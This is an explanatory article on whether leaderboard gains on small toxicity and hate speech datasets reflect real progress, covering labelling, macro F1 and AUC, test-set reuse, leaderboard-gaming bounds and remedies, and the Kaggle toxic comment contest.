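# Do rankings on small toxicity and hate speech benchmarks measure progress?

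## What a ranking on a moderation dataset measures

Automatic hate speech detection uses a computer to decide whether a text attacks people for who they are. Toxicity detection is looser and covers comments rude or hostile enough to spoil a conversation. Social media companies use classifiers for both tasks to remove posts or queue them for human moderators. Chatbot developers use guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.

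Researchers compare classifiers by their scores on a test split, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores on one test split. A top score that rises from year to year may reflect better detection, but part of the rise can also come from how the test was built or how many times researchers have evaluated systems on it.

### How researchers build a dataset

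*Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) reports that three datasets dominate the field. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built one of them for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase.org, where internet users record terms they regard as hate speech. The search led them to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. Workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks, labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. At least three people labeled each tweet. The researchers used the majority label and removed tweets without one, which left 24,802.

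The keyword search saves money because fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. Labeling 25,000 random tweets would cost just as much and would yield at most 750 hateful examples. But as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) points out, the search also excludes hateful tweets that don't contain the listed words. Even with the search, few of the tweets collected may be hateful. In the Davidson data, a majority of coders labeled only 5% of the tweets as hateful, and all of them did so for 1.3%.

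Majority voting is the usual way to settle such disagreements. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that rely on it and 12 that bring in additional annotators.

Finally, the researchers divide the labelled posts into training, development and test splits. Developers train the system on the training split and compare settings on the development split. They should not use the test split until the end, so that the test score estimates how well the system performs on posts not used to build it.

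### What the labels cover

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as language that directly attacks or promotes hate towards a group or its members because of their identity, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language includes anything strongly impolite or profane, whoever the target is. A quoted rap lyric can be offensive without being hateful, and hate speech may contain no swear words. Toxicity is also a broad category. The Kaggle toxic comment contest uses six labels for Wikipedia comments (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate), and only the last corresponds to hate speech.

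Dataset builders define hate speech differently. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, whose 2016 dataset separates racist and sexist tweets from the rest, included the use of a racist or sexist slur in their criteria for hate speech. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that a word, however offensive, was not enough on its own to make a tweet hate speech. HatEval, a 2019 contest, covered only hatred of women or immigrants. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that these are essentially different tasks, even though the data have a lot in common.

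Later papers that report results on the Davidson dataset regroup its labels again, in different ways. *HateCheck* (2020) uses 24,783 tweets from the dataset and merges "offensive" with "neither", which makes 5.8% of the tweets positive examples. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) uses the same tweets but merges "offensive" with "hate speech", which makes 83% of them positive.

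### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Take 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful, and a system that flags 30:

| | System flags the post | System passes the post |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (50) | 20 | 30 |
| Not hateful (950) | 10 | 940 |

The system classifies 960 posts correctly, an accuracy of 96%. That is only one percentage point more than a program that passes every post would score.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, here 20 out of 30, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags, 20 out of 50, or 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.50. The same calculation for the non-hateful class gives an F1 of 0.98. Macro F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores with equal weight, giving 0.74. For the program that passes everything, F1 on hate is zero and macro F1 is 0.49. The two systems differ by one point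 in accuracy but by 25 points in macro F1, which is why researchers prefer macro F1 when few posts are hateful.

Because macro F1 weights the classes equally, catching one more of the 50 hateful posts raises the system's score by about one point, from 0.74 to 0.75, and papers have claimed progress based on smaller gains.

An average that weights classes by size hides poor performance on a rare class. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their own classifier, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, giving an F1 of 0.51. The choice of positive class matters just as much. A program that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 0.91 on the positive class in the merged data, where 83% of tweets are positive, but only 0.11 in the *HateCheck* version.

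AUC is the probability that a system scores a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC is convenient for contests because it doesn't require a cut-off for flagging and doesn't depend on the share of toxic posts. But a moderator has to pick a cut-off, and a system with a high AUC can still flag many non-toxic posts.

### How a published score can exceed performance in use

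A benchmark is saturated when the best systems' scores are too close together, or too near the ceiling, to tell the systems apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term only when both are true and call close scores alone "stagnation", though they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They found high saturation in 29 of 60 language model benchmarks. The count depends on their formula, which treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so 1,000 items count as about 32. When they used the full *n* instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. They also found less saturation in larger tests, but the formula partly guarantees that result.

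Adaptive overfitting occurs when earlier results on a test split guide later choices and so inflate the score on that same split. A team that tries twenty versions of a model and reports the one with the best test score has adapted to the test, even if nobody on the team has read any of the test posts. Systems on a leaderboard may still be far apart in score when there is adaptive overfitting, and a leaderboard can be saturated without it.

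To see where the inflation sits, it helps to imagine a third score between the published one and the one in use: the score the system would be expected to get on fresh posts, collected and labelled in the same way as the test split. Then

published score − score in use = (published score − fresh score) + (fresh score − score in use).

The decomposition adapts one that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a study of image recognition. They call the first bracket the adaptivity gap: the score on the reused test split minus the expected score on fresh data from the same distribution. They treat training on the test set as its extreme case. In moderation research it is useful to list leakage separately, meaning information from the test examples that reaches the system during training, because the remedy is to clean the split rather than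 to limit how often people look at it. The first bracket also includes sampling error, the chance variation in a score that comes from testing on a finite number of examples. If fifty equally good teams enter a contest, this variation will still put one of them first.

The second bracket is the drop in performance caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is tested or used on.

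| Cause | How it arises | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Duplicate posts, or features computed with the test posts included, carry test information into training | Researchers remove the overlap and retrain, and the score falls |
| Adaptivity gap | Developers pick settings by their earlier scores on the same test split | On fresh posts from the same source, heavily tuned systems lose more than systems that nobody tuned on the test |
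| Lucky sampling error | Many entrants take one test, and its particular posts happen to suit some of them | A second draw from the same source reshuffles the top places, even where each team had a single attempt |
| Distribution shift | Posts in use differ in topic, period, platform, share of hate or labelling rule | Fresh posts from the same source give the old score, while posts from elsewhere lower it, for untuned systems too |

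A classifier's flags can be much less reliable on a platform than on a benchmark just because a smaller share of the content is abusive. On average, 36.7% of the content in the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed is abusive, while the figure on real platforms is likely below 1%. If a classifier catches 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 91% of its flags would be correct in a dataset with the average share of abuse, but only 15% would be correct on a platform with 1% abuse.

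A dataset artifact is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset only because of how the data were collected or labelled. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, for example, "football" is among the words most strongly associated with hate. A system that learns this association does well on the test split and would do equally well on fresh tweets from the same collection, but it does worse on posts from other sources.

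### Why moderation datasets are exposed

Many moderation datasets are small. The 63 in Vidgen and Derczynski's review range from 469 posts to 17 million, and an earlier survey they cite found that most datasets had fewer than 10,000. If a fifth of a 10,000-post dataset is held out for testing, the test set has 2,000 posts. At the rate in the Davidson dataset, about 100 of those would be labeled as hate speech.

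Subgroups are smaller still. Rahman and colleagues built a dataset without keyword filtering and tested three neural networks on 946 tweets from it. Of these, 134 were hateful, and only 15 of those contained no word from a standard list of hate terms. The recall figures show that the networks caught four, two and one of those 15 tweets, though their F1 scores of 27, 14 and 9 out of 100 look like a clear ranking.

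The labels are also open to dispute. HateXplain contains 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labelled by three people as normal, offensive or hateful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement among HateXplain's annotators of 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such figures can overstate disagreement when one class is rare. In the Rahman study, for example, annotators agreed 72% of the time, but their agreement was 0.16 on one standard index and 0.58 on another.

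More direct evidence comes from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). A classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed those disagreements judged 335 of the labels problematic, or 17% of the test sample. Because they reviewed only disagreements, the check was almost certain to favor the classifier, and it missed any bad labels that the classifier had matched. Even so, a one-point lead means little if perhaps one label in six is doubtful.

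Most hate speech datasets lack a standard division into training, development and test data, unlike general language benchmarks such as the question-answering set SQuAD. Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020), in *In Data We Trust*, found studies that divided their data 70:30, 80:20, 70:15:15, 60:20:20 or 80:10:10, and others that tested on each of five or ten parts of the data in turn. Cleaning steps varied too, and papers listed under the Davidson dataset used between 3,000 and 24,802 tweets. Madukwe and colleagues judged that none of five public datasets had a consistent split or a common metric, which is harsh on HatEval, since it supplied a test split for its contest. Where researchers share only tweet identifiers, the data also shrinks as tweets are deleted.

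The problem continued after that review. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) combined 13 Twitter datasets and made its own 70/10/20 split for any dataset whose creators had not supplied a split. Davidson and colleagues held out 10% of their sample while choosing a model, then trained the final model on the entire dataset and used it to label every tweet. They do not state which of these setups produced their scores.

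If a dataset has no standard split and every paper draws its own test posts, the field cannot adaptively overfit to one shared test set. But each author can still tune on a private test set, or keep whichever of several random splits gives the best score, and outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better system or an easier test.

### Real gains or fitted ones

One position holds that the gains are mostly real. The best evidence for it comes from image recognition rather than moderation. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection steps to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for nearly a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the systems ranked in almost the same order, and the better ones lost less accuracy. The best system led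 one of the oldest by 12.8 points on the old CIFAR-10 test and by 22.4 on the new one. If the later systems had merely adapted to the old images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

The opposing view is that the gains come mostly from fitting models to the test. Yin and Zubiaga write that the performance of hate speech models "had been severely over-estimated", because scores drop when researchers train on one dataset and test on another. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes detectors that often learn shortcuts specific to one dataset, and links inflated performance claims to a mismatch between definitions of hate speech and how annotators apply them.

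These positions are less opposed than they sound, since every system's score can drop even when progress is real. The image classifiers lost up to 15 points and kept their order. The two views differ on whether a lead on the old test holds up on new posts, and checking this requires scoring many systems, old and new, on both. If each point gained on the old test comes with roughly a point on the new one, the gains are real, even if scores have fallen overall. If the newer systems score no better than the older ones on the new posts, the gains were specific to the old test. Image researchers could check this with new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items. Moderation researchers often have only a few hundred hateful posts for the comparison, with labels that the annotators disagreed about.

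## How repeated use of a test set can inflate scores

A system's test score differs from its true accuracy because of sampling error, even when nobody has misused the test. The size of the difference depends on the number of items, *n*, the number of systems tested, *k*, and whether developers saw earlier scores before building later systems.

### One system, many systems, and systems built on feedback

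If a team finishes a system before anyone scores it, the system's test accuracy has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is its true accuracy and *n* is the number of test items. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many items. At a true accuracy of 80% on 860 items, the size of the test set used to rank 104 teams at OffensEval 2019, the standard error is 1.4 points, and about one score in twenty will be off by more than 2.7 points. On 64,000 items, the standard error is 0.16 points.

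Now suppose that *k* teams all finish before the scoring starts. Any of them may get lucky, and the winner probably did. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case: the probability that at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*). Setting that to 5% and solving gives

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*).

On 860 items, this comes to 4.6 points for one system, 6.9 for 100 and 8.7 for 10,000. Because *k* appears inside a logarithm, each hundredfold increase in systems adds only about two points. The error is usually written without constant factors, as order √(log *k* / *n*).

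The bound assumes that nobody used the test scores to choose a system. Once a developer uses earlier scores to choose the next system, that system depends on the test items and the bound no longer applies. In the worst case, the error then grows to order √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is no longer inside a logarithm. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe this change as an exponential loss in *k*.

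### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt reach this worst case with an attack that never looks at a single test item. A slightly stronger version works as follows, on a test with two equally common labels:

1. Submit *k* random labellings of the test items and note their scores.
2. Wherever a labelling scored below half, flip every label in it.
3. Label each item by majority vote of the *k* labellings, and submit the result.

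If *k* = 100 and *n* = 860, a random labelling gets half the items right on average, with a standard error of 0.5/√860, or 1.7 points. Its score differs from 50% by an average of √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors, or 1.36 points. Flipping turns a score of 48.64% into 51.36%, so after step 2 the labellings score 51.36% on average.

Each labelling is therefore correct on any one item with probability 0.5136, independently of the others. The number of correct labels out of 100 averages 51.36, with a standard deviation of √100/2 = 5. The majority is right when this number exceeds 50, which is 1.36/5 = 0.27 standard deviations below the average. A normal distribution has 60.7% of its mass above that point, so the majority vote scores about 61% on the leaderboard. On new posts the same procedure is right half the time, because the labels are random guesses.

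With 64,000 items, the average distance from 50% is 0.16 points. The threshold lies 0.03 standard deviations below the average, and the vote scores 51.3%. For any *k* and *n*, the reported accuracy is Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small gains this is close to ½ + 0.32√(*k*/*n*), so the gain grows at the worst-case rate.

| True accuracy 50% in every row | 860 items | 64,000 items |
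|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one random labelling | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected score of the best of 100 random labellings | 54.3% | 50.5% |
| Score of the vote of 100 labellings after flipping | 60.7% | 51.3% |

The middle row shows the effect of luck alone, without feedback. The extra 6.4 points in the bottom row for 860 items come from using the scores to build a new submission. Using a thousand random labellings this way would raise the score on the small test to 81%, while the large test would need about 7,400 to reach even 61%.

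Blum and Hardt's version keeps only the labellings that score above 50%, which halves the number used in the vote and would give a score of about 58% on 860 items. They tested it on simulated labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard and holding out another 8,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily, while the score on the held-out labels stayed at chance. Rounding the scores helps little unless it is very coarse. The attack still works with errors of up to 1/√*n* in the reported scores, where *n* is the number of test items. That is 3.4 points on 860 items, whereas Kaggle, the company that runs the contests, rounded to five decimal places.

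Honest teams don't submit coin flips, but a team does a milder version of the same thing when it tries many models, keeps those that did well on the test set and averages their predictions.

### Leaderboards that give less away

The attack depends on learning whether each guess scored above or below half. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of this information. The organiser's program computes each submission's error on the test set and compares it with the lowest error published so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

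The proof counts the possible histories of a contest. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so if each published improvement must exceed a margin of η, the published rate can fall only about 1/η times. A list of when it fell, and to what value, contains everything the participant has learned from the leaderboard. Few such lists are possible, so a given strategy can produce only a limited number of different systems, and the bound for systems fixed in advance can be extended to all of them. A smaller margin lets the leaderboard show finer improvements but reveals more about the test set. With the best choice of margin, the published figure is off by at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the participant behaves. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the method and improved the dependence on *n* from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4).

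The Ladder's guarantee is nearly useless for a small test. Ignoring constants, it only limits the error to 24 points for 100 submissions on 860 items. The Ladder does far better in practice than the proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new system and the best so far. If two systems differ in correctness on 10% of 860 items, that margin is 1.1 points. When this version was tested against a form of the guessing attack adapted to the Ladder, its error was no larger than chance alone would produce.

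They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, whose public leaderboard was scored on 3,600 items. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, with a few swaps in the top ten. Those swaps meant little, because only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the one in first place on the 8,400 items that decided the final ranking, after correction for multiple tests.

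The Ladder also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts someone controls.

The reusable holdout solves the related problem of how a researcher can keep checking ideas against the same held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a version called Thresholdout. The researcher works freely on the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the program computes the value on both sets. If the two values agree to within a threshold with random noise added, it returns only the training value. If they disagree, it returns the held-out value plus noise and deducts one from a budget. The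 program stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the program differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out item would barely change the probability of any answer. A researcher who can't learn much about individual items can't fit a classifier to the quirks of those items. The number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the researcher's ideas don't fail the check too often.

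In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data in which no attribute predicted the label. They generated 20,000 items with 10,000 random attributes each, assigned labels by coin flip, and split the items equally between training and held-out data. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in training, dropped any whose correlation did not hold up in the held-out data, and combined the rest into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the ordinary held-out score was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. When the researchers planted a weak signal in 20 attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

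Both remedies need an organiser who keeps the labels secret, and the reusable holdout requires keeping the items secret too. Neither works for a dataset that researchers download with its labels, such as the Davidson tweets, because they can score their models as many times as they like.

### Why image benchmarks held up

Most benchmarks have had no such protection, and if the worst case were typical, the heavily used ones would have become useless long ago. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests are the best evidence that this did not happen. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the old and new accuracies of all their systems. In percentages, the lines are

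new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and
new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 for ImageNet.

If leads came from tuning on the old images, the slopes would be below 1, but their 95% confidence intervals run from 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had also expected more overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 takes little compute and researchers have probably tuned on it more, but they found no more.

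Sampling error can't explain the drops either, since with 10,000 images it is only about one percentage point at 95% confidence. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test, which supports their view that accuracy fell because the new images were harder.

This argument has gaps. If every system's score were inflated equally, the line would be lower but have the same slope, so the experiment could not detect the inflation. The lead also grows when measured in points but shrinks when measured by the ratio of errors. The oldest type of system made nine times as many errors as the best one on the old CIFAR-10 test, but only six times as many on the new test. The ranking also changed at the very top. The system in first place on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and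 the system in fourth place came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test.

Still, nothing here looks like the guessing attack, and a survey of more than a hundred Kaggle contests by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This has several possible explanations, which can all be true.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If they react only when a new system clearly beats the previous best, most of the information in the scores doesn't influence the next design.

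Competing systems also tend to give similar answers. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet systems. On average, both systems in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if systems with those accuracies made mistakes independently. When a new system gives nearly the same answers as an old one, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, so testing the new system adds little risk of a misleading score. For the 50,000-image test, the standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that about 257,000 systems, fixed in advance, will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number roughly fourfold.

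Those figures depend heavily on the size of the test. With 860 items and the same average accuracy, a single system's score would be off by more than one point about half the time. Mania and colleagues leave open whether the similarity extends beyond image classification. It seems likely in moderation, where many teams fine-tune the same few pretrained language models, but similarity would only make the error grow more slowly with *k*, without reducing the error that a single system already has.

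Scores are harder to inflate when a test has more classes. If a guess does worse than chance on a two-class test, the guesser can flip it and gain as much as from a guess that did better, whereas ruling out one label on a thousand-class test still leaves 999 others. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. By the formula above, 5,000 random guesses would gain 10 points on a balanced two-class test of the same size. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet attack started from a system that was already about 75% accurate.

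This protection is weak for moderation tasks, which usually have two or three classes. Going from two to three raises the minimum number of submissions by only 50%.

Feldman and colleagues also suggest reading *n* as the number of items that are hard to classify, because an attacker with a good system can keep its answers on the easy ones. Suppose a team is confident about 710 of 860 posts and no better than chance on the other 150. If it submits 100 random labellings of those 150 posts, reverses the labellings that score worse than chance, and takes a majority vote on each post, it will get 74% of them right instead of 50%. This adds 36 correct posts, or 4.2 points on the whole test, without any improvement in the system.

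### How much ordinary tuning costs

Deliberate attacks are rare, but nearly all developers tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Two recent studies measured what happens when developers pick these settings based on a noisy score.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded scores on both the validation data used to choose configurations and separate test data. They define overtuning, the loss from tuning for too long, as the test error of the final configuration minus the lowest test error of any configuration that had led on validation score during the run. To compare runs, they divide this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any of those leading configurations made over the starting one. A value of 0 means no loss,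 and a value of 1 or more means the final configuration is no better on the test data than the starting one.

About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain from tuning. In roughly 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the final configuration was no better than the starting one, or worse. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely helped, because the fraction of the gain lost is unstable when the gain is that small. The collections differed a lot. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

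Overtuning leaves the developer with a worse system than one they already had. This is a different harm from an inflated score, because validation scores can be too high for every configuration while the best one still scores highest. Schneider and colleagues warn about overtuning particularly for small datasets.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert asked how much a developer gains by tuning on the test split, against the textbook rule. The developers of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that moderation researchers often fine-tune, did this when they picked their best models on the development split of a language benchmark and reported results on that same split, because the official test labels were secret.

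The study tested eight model architectures on each of two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run, the researchers made a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with randomly drawn settings. They then picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy. The difference between the two models' test accuracies is the gain from cheating by selecting on the test set. Doing 30 runs for each architecture on each task required training 36,000 models.

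Tuning on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, in some cases after only three configurations. But the advantage was usually small. On CIFAR-10 it was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning every architecture on the test set hardly changed their ranking. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is fairly benign if everyone does it, and they urge researchers to disclose it.

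This condition matters because a system tuned on the test set has an unfair lead over one tuned on validation data. The least reassuring results came from MRPC, the benchmark most like a moderation dataset. MRPC has two classes, since it asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its pool held only 4,076 examples. The gain from tuning on the test set was zero in just 13% of MRPC runs, and for four of the eight architectures it exceeded the variation between runs, by up to 13%.

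Neither study comes close to the √(*k*/*n*) case either, because the scores influenced only the final pick. Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random, and the runs that Schneider and colleagues counted used random search or a fixed grid. This is the milder problem of choosing the best of *k* systems fixed in advance, whereas developers on a real leaderboard look at the results and then design something new. In an experiment on 64 datasets that Schneider and colleagues describe, a search guided by earlier scores overfitted the validation data more than random search did, though it also found slightly better systems.

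### Benchmarks that return several scores

The explanation that researchers behave like the Ladder works only if there is a single best score to beat. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) examines benchmarks that score systems on several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. A system can then be best under one weighting and mediocre under another, so many more submissions count as a new record, and each record releases information about the test.

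Their theorem concerns how many test items are needed to keep the best score accurate under every weighting after *k* submissions, given the best possible method of reporting. For a fixed number of criteria, the test has to grow only in proportion to log *k*, as it would without any feedback. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the requirement rises to order √*k*. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000. The theorem covers the worst case over all benchmarks and developers, but it assumes a careful organiser. If the leaderboard publishes raw scores, the guessing attack works with a single criterion, and the test has to grow in proportion to *k*.

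Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack resembles the random guessing above, but it starts from two good models instead of coin flips. Each submission is a router that sends each prompt to one of the two models at random. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combines the routers by majority vote. They tested the attack with two forms of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. The second showed a router's score on every task, but only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

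| Average over four benchmarks | New overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker ranks first on the reused items but not on held-out ones | 48.5% of trials | 95.2% of trials |

The results behind these averages vary widely. On HELM Lite, one of the benchmarks, the attacker became a false winner in 0.8% of trials with overall records alone and in 99.2% with scores by task. The attacks also involved far more submissions than normal use, with 32,768 on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth.

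The experiments don't overturn the evidence from image benchmarks, which came from real developers and mostly used a single accuracy figure. But they weaken one reason to expect other benchmarks to stay as reliable after repeated use. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem affects developers who are not attacking a benchmark. Moderation papers commonly report recall for each class, and sometimes accuracy for each group that the posts target, so later developers have several ways to get the best score on the same few hundred hateful posts.

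## The Kaggle toxic comment contest and its sealed second test set

Few moderation benchmarks let anyone compare scores on a reused test with scores on fresh data. Kaggle contests do, because Kaggle keeps part of each test set sealed until the contest ends. In 2018, Google and Jigsaw, its online safety unit, sponsored one such contest, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. Contestants received comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and estimated the probability that each of six labels applied to each comment. The contest score was the mean of the six AUCs, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. More than 4,500 teams entered.

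Jigsaw had to replace the first test set because some of the data had already been public, according to *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, a blog post by a member of a team that finished in the top 1%. Jigsaw collected and labelled new comments, which differed slightly from the training comments, and the contest ran a month longer than planned. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes a version of the data with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments that counted towards the scores.

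Kaggle randomly splits a contest's test items into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without seeing the labels or knowing which part an item belongs to. Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score until the contest closes, when the private scores decide the final ranking. Contestants can adapt to the public labels through months of feedback but get no feedback on the private labels, so the public score minus the private score approximates the adaptivity gap.

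### A gap of 0.0005

*Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, by Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, lists the winner's scores beside those of their own team, which came 1,074th. The blog post lists eight models from the top 1% team, and another contestant's project page, *toxic comments classification*, adds one more entry.

| System | Public AUC | Private AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.9890 | 0.9885 | 0.0005 |
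| Top 1% team, final ensemble | 0.9875 | 0.9872 | 0.0003 |
| Top 1% team, best single network | 0.9863 | 0.9857 | 0.0006 |
| Team in 1,074th place | 0.9866 | 0.9858 | 0.0008 |
| Another contestant | 0.9817 | 0.9801 | 0.0016 |
| Top 1% team, linear model | 0.9813 | 0.9821 | −0.0008 |
| Top 1% team, tree-based model | 0.9805 | 0.9792 | 0.0013 |

The leading teams' private scores did not collapse, which suggests that feedback had not seriously inflated their public scores. The most elaborate systems did not lose the most either. The top 1% team's final ensemble of about 35 models dropped by 0.0003, while its tree-based model dropped by 0.0013. The blog post says that every model except the linear one overfitted to the public leaderboard, because their private scores were lower. A slightly harder private portion of the test set would also have lowered those scores.

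Sampling error is too large to support a finer conclusion. An AUC of 0.989 has a standard error of about 0.002, by a common approximation, if 1,000 comments carry the label. The mean of the six AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.001 even if all six labels had that many examples and their errors were independent. That is twice the winner's gap, so chance could have produced the gap or hidden an inflation of the same size.

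Some causes of a high score would not show up in the gap between the public and private scores. The private scores decided who won, so the winner probably had some luck on the private part, which makes the gap look smaller. The winning team also used pseudo-labelling, which means it predicted labels for the test comments, added the comments with those labels to the training data, and trained again. Its score rose from 0.9880 to 0.9885. This is a mild form of leakage, since the system learned from the test comments, though not from their true labels. It can raise both scores alike, so the gap would not reflect it.

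The winner led the 1,074th team by 0.0024 on the public part and 0.0027 on the private part, so the lead held up on labels nobody had tuned on. But more than a thousand teams finished within 0.0027 of the winner, and a team in the top 1% missed a gold medal by 0.0002. A different sample of comments could easily have reordered neighbouring teams, even if no team had overfitted.

### The survey of 120 Kaggle contests

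In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues applied the same subtraction to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 scored entries by accuracy, 40 by AUC and 46 by one of three other measures. They analyzed the accuracy contests most closely, at three levels.

At the first level, the researchers plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. If contestants were fitting the public labels, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two accuracies were nearly equal. The exception was a contest on robot sensor data, where the organisers had not split the test data at random.

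The second level covered only the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four contests with the most submissions, two still followed the line and two strayed from it by about one percentage point. The public score was higher than the private score in one of those two, on predicting insurance purchases, and lower in the other, on speech recognition.

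At the third level, Roelofs and colleagues compared each gap with what chance would produce. Their null model keeps a submission's total number of mistakes fixed and randomly splits the test items into public and private parts of the actual sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a split produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. Without overfitting, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the curves for the four largest contests instead had too many small values. The excess was greatest for the top 10% of submissions and smallest for each team's first submission, the order expected under adaptive overfitting.

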